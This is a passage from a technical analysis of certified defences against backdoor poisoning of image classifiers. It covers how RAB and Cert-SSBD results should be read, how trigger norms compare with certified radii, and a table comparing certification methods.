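Several other results fit this reading better. With two classes, the all-to-all attack swaps the labels, so a classifier that ignores the trigger would match the attacker's labels only when it makes a mistake. RAB's triggered scores in that setting are 0.1 to 0.5% on MNIST, 11 to 13% on CIFAR-10 and 7 to 8% on ImageNette, fairly close to its error rates on clean images. Cert-SSBD's 46.3% in the same setting is what one would get by scoring every image against the label "0".

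Qiao and colleagues also tested more conspicuous triggers on MNIST. With a fixed patch in the corner, both methods score 99.95% on triggered images at radius 0. It would be strange for a defence to fail on every image of a 1 with a faint pixel but succeed on nearly every image with a visible patch. If the score counts agreement with the attacker, the patch activated the backdoor and the faint pixel didn't. That reading would also explain why their adaptive attack, designed to hurt the defence, raised Cert-SSBD's one-pixel score from 46% to 90%.

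All of this is inference from the published numbers. Qiao and colleagues define the score as the share of triggered images with correct, certified predictions, and their code is public, so somebody could check which reading is right. Until then, the triggered scores are not evidence of robustness under either reading. If the second reading is right, a high score means that the attack succeeded, and the conflicts that the 46% seemed to imply between the certified regions of clean and triggered images did not occur.

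### Common triggers next to the radii

A norm of 0.1 is unusually small for a backdoor. The table compares it with other triggers on a 28 by 28 greyscale image. The last two columns show how many training images could carry each trigger without exceeding the radius certified when 1,000 models vote unanimously, calculated with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Trigger | Norm | Images covered, σ = 0.5 | Images covered, σ = 1 |
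|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, brightened by a tenth of the range | 0.1 | 151 | 606 |
| One pixel, black to white | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Wavy stripes over a grey image, 20 grey levels at their peak | 1.6 | 0 | 2 |
| Random noise blended over a black image at 10% strength | 1.6 | 0 | 2 |
| Four pixels, black to white | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch of 3 by 3 pixels, black to white | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A white stroke 20 pixels tall, shifted sideways by half a pixel | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

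On a colour image the patch has a norm of 5.2, because every pixel has three values. Backdoor attacks typically poison hundreds or thousands of images, so a visible trigger far exceeds the l2 bound that Gaussian noise on the training set can certify. The stroke in the last row represents attacks such as WaNet, which bends the image slightly. People barely notice the bend, but it changes many pixels along every edge, and all of these changes add to the l2 norm.

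Qiao and colleagues tested a patch, WaNet and wavy stripes on MNIST but did not report the norms of these attacks. A certified radius of 1.5 in those results gives no guarantee against attacks of that size on a tenth of the training set. For a defender worried about visible patches, a certificate based on the number of altered examples is more useful, provided few enough images are poisoned.

### Why certified and measured accuracy differ

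For attacks of a given size, worst-case accuracy lies between the certified and the measured accuracy, because certified predictions withstand every such attack and each measured error shows that at least one succeeds. If the certificates covered the whole attack, worst-case accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in RAB's current benchmark is at least about 23% and at most 43%.

Part of this gap comes from using too few models, more so on ImageNette than on MNIST. On MNIST, covering a total norm of 0.24 with σ = 0.5 requires the correct label to have a true vote share of 69%. With 1,000 models, about 733 have to vote for it for the Clopper–Pearson bound to reach 69%. On ImageNette, covering 0.22 with σ = 0.2 requires a true share of 87%, and with 200 models, about 188 (94%) have to vote for the correct label. Hoeffding's bound would require all 200. Images with a true share between 87% and 94% would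 often go without a certificate only because there were too few votes, which may be why certified accuracy is so much lower on ImageNette.

Another part comes from the worst-case proof, which must cover even training procedures that nobody would use. In an example from an appendix to the RAB paper, a one-pixel trigger of norm 1 on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images succeeded 96% of the time against models trained with differential privacy. After smoothing with σ = 0.5, the ensemble labelled 57% of triggered images correctly, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 44%. Even if only five images had carried this trigger, its total norm would have been 2.2, more than four times that radius, so the noise evidently gave protection beyond what the certificate covers.

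Weak attacks make the measured accuracy too high. In the same appendix, a one-pixel trigger of norm 0.1 on 2% of the images succeeded 14% of the time on CIFAR-10, 3% on ImageNet and 0.2% on MNIST. Even the trigger of norm 1 on 10% of the MNIST images succeeded only 0.4% of the time. When a defence has almost nothing to prevent, its measured robustness is little more than ordinary accuracy. Scoring only the images that fooled an ordinary model, as the current benchmark does, removes this problem, but the attack is still not adapted to the noise. An attacker who trained against the whole noisy ensemble might do better.

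None of these three causes can explain why RAB misclassified 57 to 70% of images under the actual attack. A tighter bound or more models would not have corrected those predictions.

But the trigger can't be responsible for most of the damage either. If a triggered MNIST image gets the wrong label, the right label has at most half the ensemble's votes. The six triggers in the training set and the one on the test image each have norm 0.1, so their combined norm is 0.26. With σ = 0.5, removing all seven could raise the right label's share to at most 70%. So without any trigger, the ensemble would have been fairly divided on every image that RAB got wrong.

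The ensemble was probably just weak. Its models learned from 60 noisy images, about six of which carried the attacker's wrong labels, and RAB's guarantee leaves those labels in place. The benchmark also selects images that an ordinary model had already misclassified. Two easy controls would help separate these causes: the ensemble's accuracy on the same test images without the trigger, and the accuracy of a second ensemble trained with the correct labels.

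In the denoising experiments on clean-label poisoning, certified accuracy was zero at the perturbation size of the main attacks, so the certified and measured accuracies together hardly narrow the range of possible worst-case accuracy.

### Methods side by side

The rows are not ranked, because a certificate against small changes to every image can't be directly compared with one against arbitrary changes to ten images. "Confidence" is the probability that a certificate based on sampled votes is correct.

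| Method | What the attacker may do | Data in the main tests | What the certificate guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAB (Weber and colleagues) | Add patterns of limited total l2 norm to training images | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNette | Same label as without the patterns but with the attacker's labels; 99.9% confidence | 1,000 models, or 200 for ImageNette; about two hours on one processor for CIFAR-10 |
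| Cert-SSBD (Qiao and colleagues) | Same as RAB | Same as RAB | None proven, because the noise depends on data that may be poisoned | Same as RAB, plus under an hour to fit the noise |
| Gaussian noise with denoising | Change training images within a total l2 norm, with labels correct | CIFAR-10 | Same label as after training on clean data; high confidence | 10,000 models in 1.7 days, probably without the denoising |
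| Random flips of pixels and labels (Wang and colleagues) | Change two entries among training pixels, labels and test pixels | 100 MNIST training digits | Same label as without the changes; 99.9% confidence | 10,000 small networks |
| Random label flips | Flip a limited number of labels | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Dogfish | Same label as with the original labels; no sampling error | About the same as an ordinary prediction, for a linear model on fixed features |
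| Bagging | Insert, delete or rewrite a limited number of examples | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Same label as after clean training, for a fixed test input; 99.9% confidence for the whole test set | 1,000 models, each on a small subsample |
| Partition aggregation | Insert or delete a limited number of examples | MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB | Same as bagging, but with no sampling error | 50 to 3,000 models, which together use each example once |
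| BagFlip | Alter a limited number of examples and a few features of the test input | MNIST, CIFAR-10, EMBER | Same label as without either change; high confidence | 1,000 models, plus a table that takes hours or days to compute |
| PECAN | Insert or delete examples and add a small trigger to the test input | MNIST, CIFAR-10, EMBER | Same as BagFlip, but with no sampling error | Up to 3,000 models, with a separate check of each one for every input |
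| DP-SGD or partitioning with test noise (*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*) | Add or remove examples and move the test input within an l2 norm | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Same label as clean training gives the clean input; high confidence | Many privately trained models, or 100 to 200 models on separate parts |
| Interval bounds | Slightly change up to r examples in every batch | MNIST, retinal scans, electricity use | Limits on one model's predictions; no sampling error | Usually less than twice ordinary training, but only for short runs |
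| Exact mixed-integer programming | Alter up to r examples | Iris, diabetes, half-moons | The most test errors that any one attack can cause, if the solver finishes | Up to an hour per problem, for linear models |
| Kernel method for wide networks | Slightly change a known set of examples | Graphs with few labelled items | Same label, with certainty only for infinitely wide networks | One mixed-integer program per prediction |
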